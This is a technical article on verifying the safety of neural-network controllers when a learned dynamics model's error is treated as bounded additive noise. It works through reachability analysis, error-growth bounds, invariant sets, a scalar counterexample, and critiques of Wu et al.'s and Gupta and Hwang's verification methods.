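# Treating the error of a learned dynamics model as bounded noise added to the state

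## The method and its assumptions

A dynamics model is a function that predicts how a physical system will change over the next short interval, given the system's current state and what its controller does. Engineers use such models to design controllers for cars, drones, robot arms and chemical plants, because a crash in a model does no physical damage. Some models are simulators, which step through equations of motion that an engineer wrote down. Others are learned models, which are functions, now mostly neural networks, fitted to recordings of the system in operation. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program collects data from the system, fits a model to the data, and then looks for a controller that does well according to that model.

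Neither sort of model matches the real system exactly. A simulated mass is a few grams off, real friction is more complicated than the formula for it, and a network trained on little hard braking predicts hard braking badly. Collecting more data helps only up to a point. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, considers misspecification inevitable in any problem of real interest. A model is misspecified when no function the learner could pick matches the true dynamics in every state. So proving that a controller is safe on the model doesn't prove that it is safe on the real system.

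A common approach is to treat the next state as the learned model's prediction plus an unknown error, assume that this error always lies in a fixed bounded set, and prove the safety claim for every error in the set. The idea is more than fifty years old and still in use. For instance, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) seeks statistical safety guarantees for neural controllers over a finite horizon. It describes the environment as a deterministic function with an unknown disturbance from an admissible set, and includes modelling errors among the disturbances, along with sensor noise and actuator faults.

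### The modelling step

The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In the lane-following task of Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, it has three entries: the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its angle to the lane, and its speed. The *action* $u$ is whatever the controller sets, such as a steering angle or a motor thrust. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks the action from the state, $u = \pi(x)$. Time runs in steps, and the true system moves from $x$ to the next state $x'$ by

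$$x' = f(x,u).$$

Nobody knows $f$ exactly. What the designer has is a model $g$, learned or simulated, which takes the same inputs. The *modelling error* is the difference between the two for the same state and the same action:

$$e(x,u) = f(x,u) - g(x,u).$$

Up to here nothing is lost, because $f = g + e$ by definition. The loss comes with the next move, in which the designer gives up on knowing $e$ as a function and keeps only the claim that its values lie in some *error set* $W$. The true system then makes way for

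$$x' = g(x,u) + w, \qquad w \in W.$$

$W$ is usually a simple set, such as a ball around zero or a box with one interval per state coordinate. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, build a box from their network's errors on validation data and treat the error as an adversary's input that takes the most harmful value in the box at every state. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) uses the same additive term to represent model uncertainty or measurement noise. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies the method to a simulator, measuring the gap between simulator and hardware and adding it to the simulator as uncertainty.

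A proof about this noisy model applies to any run of the real system in which the model's errors all lie in $W$. For a real run with states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ and actions $u_0, u_1, \dots$, let $w_t = e(x_t,u_t)$ at each step. Then $x_{t+1} = g(x_t,u_t) + w_t$ holds exactly, so the real run is also a run of the noisy model with these errors as the noise. If every $w_t$ lies in $W$, this run is among those the proof covers.

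That is the whole argument, and it has one premise, the *containment assumption*: $e(x,u)$ lies in $W$ for every state and action that the system actually meets. It is easy to write down something slightly weaker. Gupta and Hwang assume that adding some element of their box to the prediction gives "a closer approximation of the true system dynamics" at each state. Closer is not enough. For the argument to go through, the sum has to equal $f$, since otherwise the real run is simply a different run from the ones in the proof. (Their box is also a high-confidence box, so any conclusion about the true system can be no more certain than the box is.)

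The argument also cannot show that a policy is unsafe. The noisy model has many runs that the real system never makes, and a single unsafe one among them makes the proof fail. Gupta and Hwang's test classifies a policy as unsafe when any state that the noisy model can reach lies in a forbidden region, but that policy may be safe on the real system.

### Origins in control theory

The set-based view of disturbances developed in the late 1960s as an alternative to modelling noise as a random variable, typically Gaussian, and designing the controller that does best on average. In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, Witsenhausen (1968) looked for the control law with the best guaranteed performance, meaning its performance under the worst disturbance, for a linear system with a bounded control and a bounded disturbance. Later that year, in *Sets of possible states of linear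 systems given perturbed observations*, Witsenhausen (1968) sought the set of all states compatible with a record of measurements when the initial state and the disturbances lie in known sets. Schweppe also worked on worst-case problems of this kind, including in a 1971 paper with Glover.

*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) gives the version closest to present use. Only the bounded sets containing the disturbances are known, and the controller must bring the state into a target set at time $N$ whatever the disturbances are. The method works backwards from time $N$. It first shrinks the target to the points that stay inside it under every possible disturbance, then collects all states from which some action leads into the shrunken target. These states form the target for time $N-1$, and repeating the two steps gives the targets for earlier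 times, down to time 0. The controller can guarantee success exactly when all the initial states lie in the set for time 0. If the state must also stay within given limits throughout, the method intersects the set at each step with the allowed states. Chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry, two of the applications Bertsekas and Rhodes had in mind, have this requirement.

In 1971, $w$ stood for an external disturbance to a system whose equations were known. Reinterpreting $w$ as the learned model's own error leaves the algebra unchanged but changes what $w$ depends on. A gust of wind does not depend on the drone's state, whereas the model's error depends on the state and the action, and therefore on the controller.

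### Which assumptions the proof needs

Work in this area tends to assume that the error is bounded and does not change with time, and that the true dynamics are deterministic.

The error must be bounded, since otherwise no bounded $W$ can contain it. *ADAPT* (2017), which encloses the error in a compact convex set containing zero, notes that such a set always exists when the state and action spaces are bounded. This is true for any reasonable dynamics, but the set can be unknown to the designer, or so large that no controller passes the test. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) states that the bound should be as tight as possible, so that the system has room to act and learn, yet wide enough to capture the unknown dynamics with confidence.

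*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) assumes that the unknown system is time-invariant and, separately, that the model error is bounded. The two assumptions are independent. Bertsekas and Rhodes describe their problem as a game in which "Nature" picks each disturbance after seeing the state and the controller's action. A controller that wins this game also succeeds against errors that vary with the state, the action or the time of day, or that follow no rule at all. Their formulation even allows the disturbance set to change from step to step, as long as the designer knows all the sets in advance. With a single $W$, the worst-case proof therefore requires $W$ to stay fixed and contain every error, but it does not restrict how $w$ varies within $W$.

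Time-invariance does matter one stage earlier, when someone estimates $W$ from data. Errors recorded in March bound the errors in June only if the system has not drifted in between, or if $W$ is large enough to cover the drift.

The proof does not strictly need deterministic dynamics either. If the true system has some randomness, $x' = f(x,u,\xi)$, the proof still works as long as $f(x,u,\xi) - g(x,u)$ lies in $W$ for every value of $\xi$. Bounded noise therefore only requires a larger $W$, but Gaussian noise will eventually push the error outside any bounded $W$. Determinism again makes estimation easier, because the error is then a function of state and action. Repeating a measurement gives the same value, and with some smoothness assumption one can bound the error between the measured points.

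Talvitie's analysis assumes deterministic dynamics that are too complex for the model to capture, and he points out that the complexity the model leaves out looks random to the learner. He gives the example of Atari games, which are fully deterministic but often seem random to human players. A worst-case proof can treat apparent and true randomness the same way, because only the spread of possible outcomes matters. The same applies when the state omits something relevant, such as a command that has not yet reached the motor.

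### How one-step errors add up

An error set describes a single step, and a safety claim usually concerns many. Suppose the designer fixes a sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ in advance and never corrects it (control theorists call this open loop). Let $x_t$ be the true states and $z_t$ the states that the model predicts when it runs on its own output, with $x_0 = z_0$. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the size of the one-step error. Let $L$ be the *Lipschitz constant* of the model in the state, the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. Adding and subtracting $g(x_t,u_t)$ gives

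$$x_{t+1} - z_{t+1} = \underbrace{f(x_t,u_t) - g(x_t,u_t)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{g(x_t,u_t) - g(z_t,u_t)}_{\text{old error, stretched}}.$$

If $d_t$ is the distance between $x_t$ and $z_t$, then $d_{t+1} \le \varepsilon + L\,d_t$. Starting from $d_0 = 0$ and applying this $N$ times,

$$d_N \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{N-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^N - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1),$$

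and $d_N \le N\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$.

How fast the bound grows depends mostly on whether the constant $L$ is below or above 1. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is about 0.09 for $L = 0.9$, 0.2 for $L = 1$, about 0.57 for $L = 1.1$, and about 66 for $L = 1.5$. For $L = 0.9$ it stays under 0.1 however long the run, while a bound of 66 is too large to be useful for most purposes. The bound is loose because $L$ is the most that one step can stretch an error at any state and in any direction. A real run will rarely meet that worst case at every step, but a proof has to allow for it.

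One could instead add and subtract $f(z_t,u_t)$. The bound then has the same form, but it uses the Lipschitz constant of the true system instead of the model's, and the one-step error is taken at the states the model predicts. This version is harder to use because nobody can compute the constant of an unknown $f$, and recorded data come from states the machine visited, which may not include the predicted states. The error at predicted states still matters a good deal for planning. Talvitie bounds the loss from planning with a flawed model in two ways. The first uses the one-step error at real states. The second uses what he calls hallucinated error, which compares the true next state with the model's prediction from a state in its own rollout. The second bound is tighter for deterministic systems and rollouts whose actions do not depend on the current state.

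If the policy computes each action from the actual state, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map $x \mapsto g(x,\pi(x))$. A good policy can make $L$ less than 1 even where the open-loop model increases the distance between states, and the accumulated error then never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$.

### Safety for N steps and safety for all time

There are two kinds of guarantee that one can try to extract from the noisy model. One covers a fixed number of steps. Let $R_0$ be the set of allowed initial states and define

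$$R_{k+1} = \{\, g(x,\pi(x)) + w \;:\; x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The *reachable set* $R_k$ contains every state the system can be in after $k$ steps, over all allowed starting states and errors. If none of $R_0, \dots, R_N$ contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for $N$ steps. The exact reachable sets of a neural network are infeasible to compute except in small cases, so verification programs compute larger sets that contain them. A safety proof that uses the larger sets is still valid, but the excess tends to grow with every step, and Wu and colleagues name this looseness over long horizons as one of the main technical obstacles in their work.

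The other guarantee has no time limit. A set $S$ of states is a *robust invariant set* if

$$g(x,\pi(x)) + w \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } w \in W.$$

This condition concerns a single step, but by induction, a system that starts in $S$ stays in $S$ forever. If $S$ contains no unsafe state, the system always remains safe. *A General Safety Framework* uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that some policy exist that keeps the state in the set. It also shows that in continuous time, this policy needs to act only when the state is on the boundary of the set. In the interior, the system can take any action, including experiments to learn.

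For linear systems, the smallest such set has an explicit formula. *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2021) gives the standard formula for $x' = Ax + Bw$ as the infinite sum of the sets $BW$, $ABW$, $A^2BW$ and so on, where adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other. Each past disturbance contributes to the current state, multiplied by $A$ once for every step since it entered the state, and the smallest invariant set consists of all the possible totals. The formula requires a stable $A$, meaning that the powers $A^t$ shrink to zero.

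The guarantee for all time is stronger, but people often settle for a finite-step guarantee. Wu and colleagues concede that theirs is "clearly weaker" than invariance. They argue that invariance has proved extremely hard to establish beyond the simplest dynamics, and that tasks often call for only a finite horizon, as when a drone needs 50 steps to get past a row of obstacles. Similarly, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) can describe the safe set exactly for a horizon of one step, even with bounded disturbances and bounded measurement noise. For an infinite horizon, it allows bounded measurement noise and finds inner approximations, which are sets of states that are certainly safe but may leave out other safe states.

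When a proof of invariance relies on a learned model, the error bound enters as a safety margin. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2023) proves that its controller always keeps the system in the safe set if the margin in the controller's safety condition exceeds a sum of error terms. Some of these terms come from the learned dynamics and the others from the controller's estimate of its environment, and several grow with the largest action allowed. A worse model requires a larger margin, and if the margin is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

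### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show both the method and the way it fails. Let the truth be

$$x' = 1.2x + u$$

and the model $x' = x + u$. The modelling error is $0.2x$. While $|x| \le 1$ it is at most 0.2 in size, so $W = [-0.2,\, 0.2]$ is a correct error set on that interval.

Under the policy $u = -0.5x$, the noisy model becomes $x' = 0.5x + w$. From anywhere in $|x| \le 1$, the next state has size at most $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$, so the interval is robustly invariant. The smallest such interval is $|x| \le 0.4$, whose radius is the infinite sum $0.2 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.4$. The designer can conclude that a state that starts in $|x| \le 1$ stays there and settles towards the smaller interval. Both conclusions hold for the real system, which obeys $x' = 0.7x$ under this policy and converges to zero.

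The difference between 0.4 and zero arises because the noisy model ignores how the error depends on the state. The real error vanishes at the origin, but the set $W$ does not shrink there. The noisy model also certifies fewer policies. For $u = -kx$, it can be used to prove that $|x| \le 1$ is invariant only when $k$ lies between 0.2 and 1.8, while on the real system the interval is invariant for every $k$ from 0.2 to 2.2. At $k = 2$, for example, the real system follows $x' = -0.8x$ and stays within the interval, but the noisy model allows the error to push in the same direction as the overshoot, which the real error never does.

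Now take the weaker policy $u = -0.1x$. The noisy model is $x' = 0.9x + w$, and the sum gives $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. Someone who has forgotten where the number 0.2 came from, and treats it as a global bound, will conclude that a state starting at 1 never exceeds 2. But the real system obeys $x' = 1.1x$. It grows by 10% a step, without end:

| Step | True state | Limit according to the noisy model | True error |
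| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.52 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0.43 |

After the first step the state is 1.1, which is outside the interval on which the error bound of 0.2 holds, so the proof no longer applies. By step 2 the system is in a state that the noisy model cannot reach, and at step 8 the state passes the limit it was never supposed to exceed.

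Even this policy has an honest guarantee, only a short one. Start from $|x| \le 0.5$. The reachable sets have radius 0.65, 0.785 and about 0.91 after one, two and three steps, all within the interval where the error bound is correct, and the fourth has radius 1.02. So the designer may claim $|x| \le 1$ for three steps. (The real system keeps within 1 for seven.)

### The region of validity

The bad conclusion came from using a correct error set outside its *region of validity*, the set of states and actions for which someone has proved, estimated or tested that containment holds. The method can look circular, because the error bound holds only while the system stays in this region, and the proof that it stays there uses the error bound. Induction avoids the circularity if the region contains the invariant set $S$ together with the actions that the policy takes there. The error at any state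 in $S$ is then in $W$, so the next state is also in $S$, and the same argument applies to it. For an $N$-step guarantee, the reachable sets $R_0$ to $R_{N-1}$ have to lie in the region. In the example, $|x| \le 1$ meets the condition under the first policy. The set claimed under the second policy, $|x| \le 2$, fails because it is twice as wide as the region.

Measuring the error on a larger region does not fix this. If the designer tests the model on $|x| \le 2$ and finds errors up to 0.4, the smallest invariant interval under $u = -0.1x$ is $|x| \le 4$. Testing on $|x| \le 4$ enlarges that interval to $|x| \le 8$. The interval is always twice as wide as the tested region, so the region never contains it. This is the right outcome because the true system runs away.

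Learned models are normally accurate near their training data and can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) explains that the error depends on the states the system visits, which depend on the controller, so a poor controller visits more of the state space and encounters larger errors. According to the paper, a single bound for the whole space would have to cover the large errors far from the data, and the margins around a planned path could become so wide that planning is impossible. The paper's own bound varies over the space, and *A General Safety Framework* likewise lets the error set depend on the state.

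In the scalar example, such a bound is $|w| \le 0.2|x|$, which holds for every $x$ and replaces $|w| \le 0.2$. The policy $u = -0.5x$ now gives $|x'| \le 0.7|x|$, so the proof correctly shows that the state goes to zero. The policy $u = -0.1x$ gives only $|x'| \le 1.1|x|$, which no longer implies the false limit of 2. The cautious designer still cannot certify $k = 2$, because the bound limits the size of the error but not its sign.

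## Verifying a trained policy on a neural network model, without and with an error set

Wu and colleagues prove safety without an error set. They assume that the true dynamics are a deterministic ReLU network, in which each hidden unit outputs $\max(0,z)$ for some weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, and that the designer knows all the weights. In the notation used so far, $f = g$ and $W$ contains only zero. Their results show how many steps a proof can cover when the model is perfect, which makes it fairly easy to work out how an error set would change that number.

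### Verifying K steps by bound propagation

The policy is also a neural network. It maps a state to an action, and the dynamics model maps that state and action to the next state. Chaining $K$ such pairs gives a single, much deeper network that maps a starting state to the state $K$ steps later. The system modeled by this network is safe at step $K$ if no starting state in a given box produces an output in the unsafe region. The verifier has to check this for every step up to $K$, because a drone that is inside an obstacle at step 5 has crashed even if it is outside the obstacle at step 6.

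Because no program can try every state in a box, bound propagation computes a second box that certainly contains all the outputs. The crudest version, interval arithmetic, passes an interval through each operation in turn, and its bounds quickly become too wide. For the scalar model from the previous section, $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.5x$, starting from $|x| \le 1$, interval arithmetic puts $u$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Adding the intervals for $x$ and $u$ gives $|x'| \le 1.5$, although the true range is $|x'| \le 0.5$, because interval addition doesn't account for $u$ and $x$ always having opposite signs. After ten steps, the computed interval has a radius of about 58 and the true one a radius of about 0.001.

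The CROWN method avoids most of this by carrying formulas instead of intervals. It bounds each ReLU unit above and below by straight lines. If $z$ lies between $-1$ and 2, for instance, $\max(0,z)$ lies below the line $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$ and above any line $sz$ with a slope $s$ between 0 and 1. CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting the appropriate line for each unit, to bound the output by linear functions of the starting state. In the scalar example it finds $x' = 0.5x$ exactly. A unit whose $z$ keeps the same sign over the whole box adds no looseness, because the ReLU is a straight line there. Wu and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that also searches for the best slopes and can split a unit's range at zero and treat the halves separately.

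For a fixed amount of computing, the bounds still get looser as the network gets deeper, and each extra step makes it deeper. Smaller starting boxes tighten the bounds because fewer units change sign inside them. The method therefore divides the starting region into a grid, first along the coordinates that appear in the safety constraints, such as a drone's position and angle.

### Training a policy that the verifier can handle

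A policy trained only for reward, or even for empirical safety, usually defeats the verifier after a few steps. Wu and colleagues therefore put the verifier's output into the training loss. Suppose an obstacle occupies the interval $[a,b]$ and the verifier's interval for the position is $[l,h]$. The penalty is

$$\max(h-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0),$$

which is zero when the interval stays clear of the obstacle and positive when the two overlap. The bounds are differentiable in the policy's weights, so gradient descent can reduce this penalty along with an ordinary safe-reinforcement-learning loss.

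Training follows a curriculum in which phase $k$ concerns safety at step $k$, because the early bounds are too loose for training to work well if it starts with the full horizon. In each phase, the verifier checks every grid cell, and training continues on the cells that fail. The next phase begins when no cell fails or training reaches a limit on rounds. Training for safety at step 30 can make the policy unsafe at step 3, so the algorithm keeps a buffer of cells that came close to the unsafe region in earlier phases and continues training on them.

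Training also takes a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass through every copy of the dynamics in the chain. To reduce this, the program can compute the box at an intermediate step and treat it as a new starting box, so that it only builds the last stretch of the chain. In lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 training epochs on one grid cell from 185.5 seconds to 24.8. Each new box discards the formulas that linked the coordinates. The same loss makes the bounds from interval arithmetic very loose, but here it happens once per stretch instead of at every operation. Wu and colleagues say the bounds tend to stay tight anyway because the training keeps tightening them.

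A single policy may still not be provably safe from every starting state. The program then groups the failing cells by the constraint they violate, fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group, and repeats until every cell has a controller proven safe. At run time, a lookup table maps the starting state to its controller. The proofs remain valid because each one covers a single controller run from a single starting cell for the whole horizon.

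### The verified horizons

Wu and colleagues compare their method with six safe-reinforcement-learning methods on five simulated tasks. The second and third columns of the table below give the largest number of steps for which the verifier can prove safety from every state in the starting region. The last column gives the share of the starting region that one controller covers at the full horizon.

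| Task (numbers in the state) | Steps verified by Wu and colleagues | Best baseline | Covered by one controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following (3) | 80 | 8 | 100% |
| Vehicle avoidance, moving obstacles (4) | 50 | 13 | 99.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles (6) | 50 | 14 | 97.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles (6) | 50 | 8 | 96.9% |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles (12) | 15 | 4 | 74.7% |

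Vehicle avoidance took two controllers in the end, and the 2D quadrotor four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

The tenfold gap in lane following overstates the difference between the policies. A baseline's score is the longest horizon over which the verifier can prove safety from *every* starting state, so a few unproven cells can lower it sharply. The baseline RESPO scores 7, yet the verifier can prove 80-step safety for 99.8% of its starting region. The gap for the drones is stronger evidence, because for most baselines the verifier cannot prove any part of the starting region safe over the full horizon. The verified policy earns a lower average reward in lane following, 214 against 383 for the best baseline, but rewards on the other tasks are mostly comparable.

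The horizons are also short in real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Whole episodes of 500 steps were checked only by sampling, and none of ten million sampled starts led to a violation on any of the five tasks.

### What the proof assumes about the model

The version that Wu and colleagues revised in November 2024 has no disturbance term and does not treat modelling error as bounded noise. It also gives no figure for how closely the networks fit the equations they replace. Wu and colleagues justify using network models on the grounds that ReLU networks can represent many known systems "exactly or approximately". A safety proof for the network also holds for the original system if the representation is exact, but not necessarily if it is approximate.

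The fit in these experiments is certainly approximate. The lane-following network has two hidden layers of eight units each and stands in for a bicycle model of the car, whose equations contain sines, cosines and an arctangent. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it cannot equal a curved function on any interval. The network would therefore have a modelling error even for a car that obeyed the bicycle equations perfectly, leaving aside the effects of real tyres. The ten million sampled runs probably don't test this error either, since the problem as Wu and colleagues define it has only one transition function, the network.

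The theorem is still correct for the network. In this case the designer also has the original equations and could try to prove a bound on the difference between them and the network.

### What an error set would add at these horizons

Adding an error set to the verification is easy to program. The errors $w_0, \dots, w_{K-1}$ can enter the chain as extra inputs, each confined to $W$, and bound propagation then gives an output box that allows for all of them. For lane following, this would add $80 \times 3 = 240$ inputs, which is too many to split into a grid, but the linear bounds can handle them without splitting. The harder problem is keeping the box small enough to miss the obstacles.

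The error-growth formula from the previous section gives an idea of the scale of the deviation. The table uses an illustrative one-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with $L$ equal to 1.1 or 0.9. The last column shows how small the one-step error would have to be to keep the deviation under 0.2. In lane following, 0.2 is the distance between the edge of the starting region, at 0.5 from the lane centre, and the safety limit at 0.7.

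| Steps | Deviation bound, $L = 1.1$ | Deviation bound, $L = 0.9$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ for a deviation of 0.2, $L = 1.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 0.10 | 0.00017 |
| 80 | 205 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

With $L = 1.1$, an 80-step guarantee would need a model accurate to about one part in a hundred thousand at every step, which is too much to expect from a network with sixteen hidden units. With $L = 0.9$, an error of up to 0.02 would be tolerable for any horizon.

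A Lipschitz constant of 1.1 for a step of 0.02 seconds is about right for the 2D quadrotor near hover. A tilt of $\theta$ radians changes the sideways speed by roughly $9.81 \times 0.02 \times \theta \approx 0.2\,\theta$ in one step, and this coupling alone gives a constant of about 1.10 in the Euclidean norm. But multiplying by 1.1 fifty times overstates the error, because a real error does not keep pointing in the worst direction. In the linearised equations, if the model is wrong by 0.01 radians of tilt at every step, always to the same side, and nothing corrects it, then after 50 steps the drone is about 0.77 metres off course and moving sideways at about 2.4 metres per second. This error is several times smaller than the bound of 11.6, but it is still too large to be useful, since the obstacles in this task are at most 0.4 wide.

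These figures are open-loop, but the policies react to the state, so the relevant constant is the closed-loop one, which Wu and colleagues do not report. Their training penalises large boxes, and the easiest way to keep boxes small over 50 steps is a policy that brings neighbouring states closer together. Such a policy would have a closed-loop constant near or below 1, so the trained policies may well tolerate a useful amount of error. Checking this would require running the verification again with $W$ included.

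### A box of errors from validation data

Gupta and Hwang do include an error set. Their model is also a neural network, which predicts the change in the state over one time step, and the policy they verify is another network trained on that model. The method works with most common activation functions, not only ReLU.

They get the error set from validation data that they kept out of training. For each recorded transition, they subtract the recorded change in state from the change the network predicts, which gives a list of errors for each coordinate of the state. They take the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each list and let the error in coordinate $i$ range over $\pm 3\sigma_i$. The error set is the box $W$, the product of these intervals.

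The main example is a simulated ground robot with two state coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Three models, trained on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, gave these boxes:

| Training samples | $\sigma_x$ | $\sigma_y$ | Half-widths of the box ($3\sigma_x$, $3\sigma_y$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.00114 | 0.00120 | 0.0034, 0.0036 |
| 600 | 0.00045 | 0.00053 | 0.0014, 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.00042 | 0.0009, 0.0013 |

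These errors are small for a robot that starts within 0.7 of the origin and has to reach a goal at $(6.0, 4.5)$, but they would still matter over a long run. With the first box, 100 steps could move the robot by 0.36 in a direction where the policy doesn't correct deviations and the dynamics neither stretch nor shrink them.

### The error as an adversary in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Bound propagation pushes boxes forward through the network. Gupta and Hwang compute the reachable states with a partial differential equation instead, in continuous time, where the state moves at the rate $\dot{x} = g(x,\pi(x)) + w$. (The network predicts a change per step, so one has to divide both the prediction and the box by the length of the step to get rates.)

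To find the starting states from which the robot may hit an obstacle, describe the obstacle by a function $\ell$ that is negative inside it, zero on its boundary and positive outside, such as the distance to the boundary with a minus sign inside. Let time run from $-T$ to 0, and let $V(x,t)$ be the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot can reach between time $t$ and time 0, if it is at $x$ at time $t$ and the errors do as much harm as they can. If $V(x,-T) \le 0$, some sequence of errors leads from $x$ into the obstacle. At time 0 there is no time left to move, so $V(x,0) = \ell(x)$. Going backwards from there, $V$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

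$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\,H\} = 0, \qquad H = \min_{w \in W}\; \nabla V \cdot \big(g(x,\pi(x)) + w\big).$$

Here $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$, which points in the direction in which safety increases fastest, and $H$ is the rate at which the robot's safety changes under the worst error. If $H$ is negative, the robot can get closer to the obstacle given a little more time, so $V$ drops. The inner minimum with zero stops $V$ from rising again, so a path that enters the obstacle and comes out the other side still counts as a collision.

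An equation with a minimisation inside it at every point and every moment sounds expensive. But the error enters as a plain sum and the box is a product of intervals, so the minimisation has a closed form. Write $p_i$ for the components of $\nabla V$ and $\bar w_i$ for the half-widths of the box. The error contributes

$$p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + \dots + p_n w_n,$$

and each term involves its own $w_i$ and nothing else. The worst choice is $w_i = -\bar w_i$ where $p_i$ is positive and $w_i = +\bar w_i$ where it is negative. The total is $-\sum_i |p_i|\,\bar w_i$, and therefore

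$$H = \nabla V \cdot g(x,\pi(x)) - \sum_i |p_i|\,\bar w_i.$$

Gupta and Hwang write the formula for a goal that the robot should reach. In this case the harmful error keeps the robot away from the goal, and the sum has a plus sign. They note that the optimisation flips for an obstacle. The derivation doesn't require the box to be the same everywhere, so the half-widths in the formula could depend on the state. This would allow a small error near the training data and a large one far from it.

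### Forward and backward tubes

The set of states with $V(x,-T) \le 0$ is the *backward reachable tube* of the obstacle, which contains all the states from which a collision within time $T$ is possible. A *forward reachable tube* contains all the states that the robot can reach from the starting region. Neither tube is built around a planned path. The procedure computes the forward tube first. If this tube does not touch any obstacle, the policy passes. Otherwise, the procedure computes the backward tubes of the obstacles and removes them from the starting region. Any states that remain are safe starting states, so the policy may still be usable from a smaller region.

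Gupta and Hwang define both the forward and backward tubes with the phrase "for all" errors in the box. That is right for a goal, where one wants the states that arrive whatever the error is. But for an obstacle, the cautious set is larger and contains every state that *some* error can bring to a collision. Their remark about flipping the optimisation gives the correct set for the backward tube. For the forward tube, they say only that the equation runs from an initial condition instead of a final one, so anyone who reimplements it has to work out the correct set themselves.

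For each of the three ground-robot models, Gupta and Hwang checked the policy after 100, 300 and 600 training episodes. Because the robot was simulated, they could also compute the forward tube with the true dynamics. The learned and true dynamics gave the same verdict in all nine cases. Every policy was unsafe because of the second obstacle, and none could hit the first. The safe starting sets agreed less closely. The model with the least data gave the most accurate sets. The other two gave mostly small errors, although for one policy the method correctly found that no start was safe. The paper doesn't report the size or direction of these errors. The direction matters most, because a computed set that leaves out some safe starts is only cautious, while one that includes unsafe starts is wrong.

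In the aerial example, a drone with three position coordinates flies between two cylindrical obstacles, using a model trained on 1,000 data points. The policy again fails on one obstacle. Here the computed safe set is smaller than the true one, so the error is on the cautious side. The "true" set in both examples comes from random trajectories, which could miss a rare collision. Since all ten policies failed, the experiments never tested the most valuable verdict, that a policy is safe from the whole starting region.

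The method stores $V$ on a grid, so it can represent sets of any shape, including ones with holes or separate pieces. Boxes and other convex shapes would have to cover the gaps. Gupta and Hwang call the tubes exact for this reason, which seems too strong, because a numerical solution on a finite grid can fall on either side of the true boundary, while α,β-CROWN always errs outwards. The grid also limits the dimension, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At 100 points per axis, the ground robot needs ten thousand grid points, the aerial example needs a million, and the quadrotor that Wu and colleagues verify, whose state has 12 numbers, would need $10^{24}$. The toolbox used in the experiments has handled up to ten dimensions, which Gupta and Hwang consider enough for most physical systems.

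### Does the box contain the error?

Gupta and Hwang assume only that some element of their box brings the model closer to the truth, which is weaker than assuming that the box contains the true error. If the true error at some state is 0.01, even a box of $\pm 0.000001$ satisfies this. Whenever the model is wrong, a small enough step in the right direction reduces its error, so the assumption holds for every box with some width and can't justify choosing a particular one.

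So the guarantee depends entirely on the $3\sigma$ rule, which does not bound every error. If the errors are Gaussian, 0.27% of them lie outside three standard deviations. A run of 100 steps with two coordinates involves 200 predictions, and if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one falls outside the box would be about 42%. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to one error in nine to lie that far out. An error outside the box need not cause a collision, but the proof no longer covers that run.

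A standard deviation also measures spread around the mean error, while the box is centred on zero. A model that is consistently wrong by 0.005, with a spread of 0.001, gets a box of $\pm 0.003$, which excludes nearly all of its errors. Least-squares fitting tends to remove a constant bias over the whole dataset, but it can easily leave a positive bias in one region and a negative bias in another. A robot that stays in one region for a while is then subject to the same bias at every step.

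The validation data come from the same data set as the training data, so they show how accurate the model is on states like those it was trained on. The policy may reach other states, and Gupta and Hwang give sampling bias as the reason a learned model can be inaccurate.

If we replace the weak assumption with the requirement that the error set contain the model's error at every state in the tube, the closed form, the equation and the tubes stay the same, and they now give a real guarantee, apart from the grid error. The experiments agree with the true dynamics because the models were accurate in the region the robot crossed. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two simulations.

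### Reachability inside training and planning in 2026

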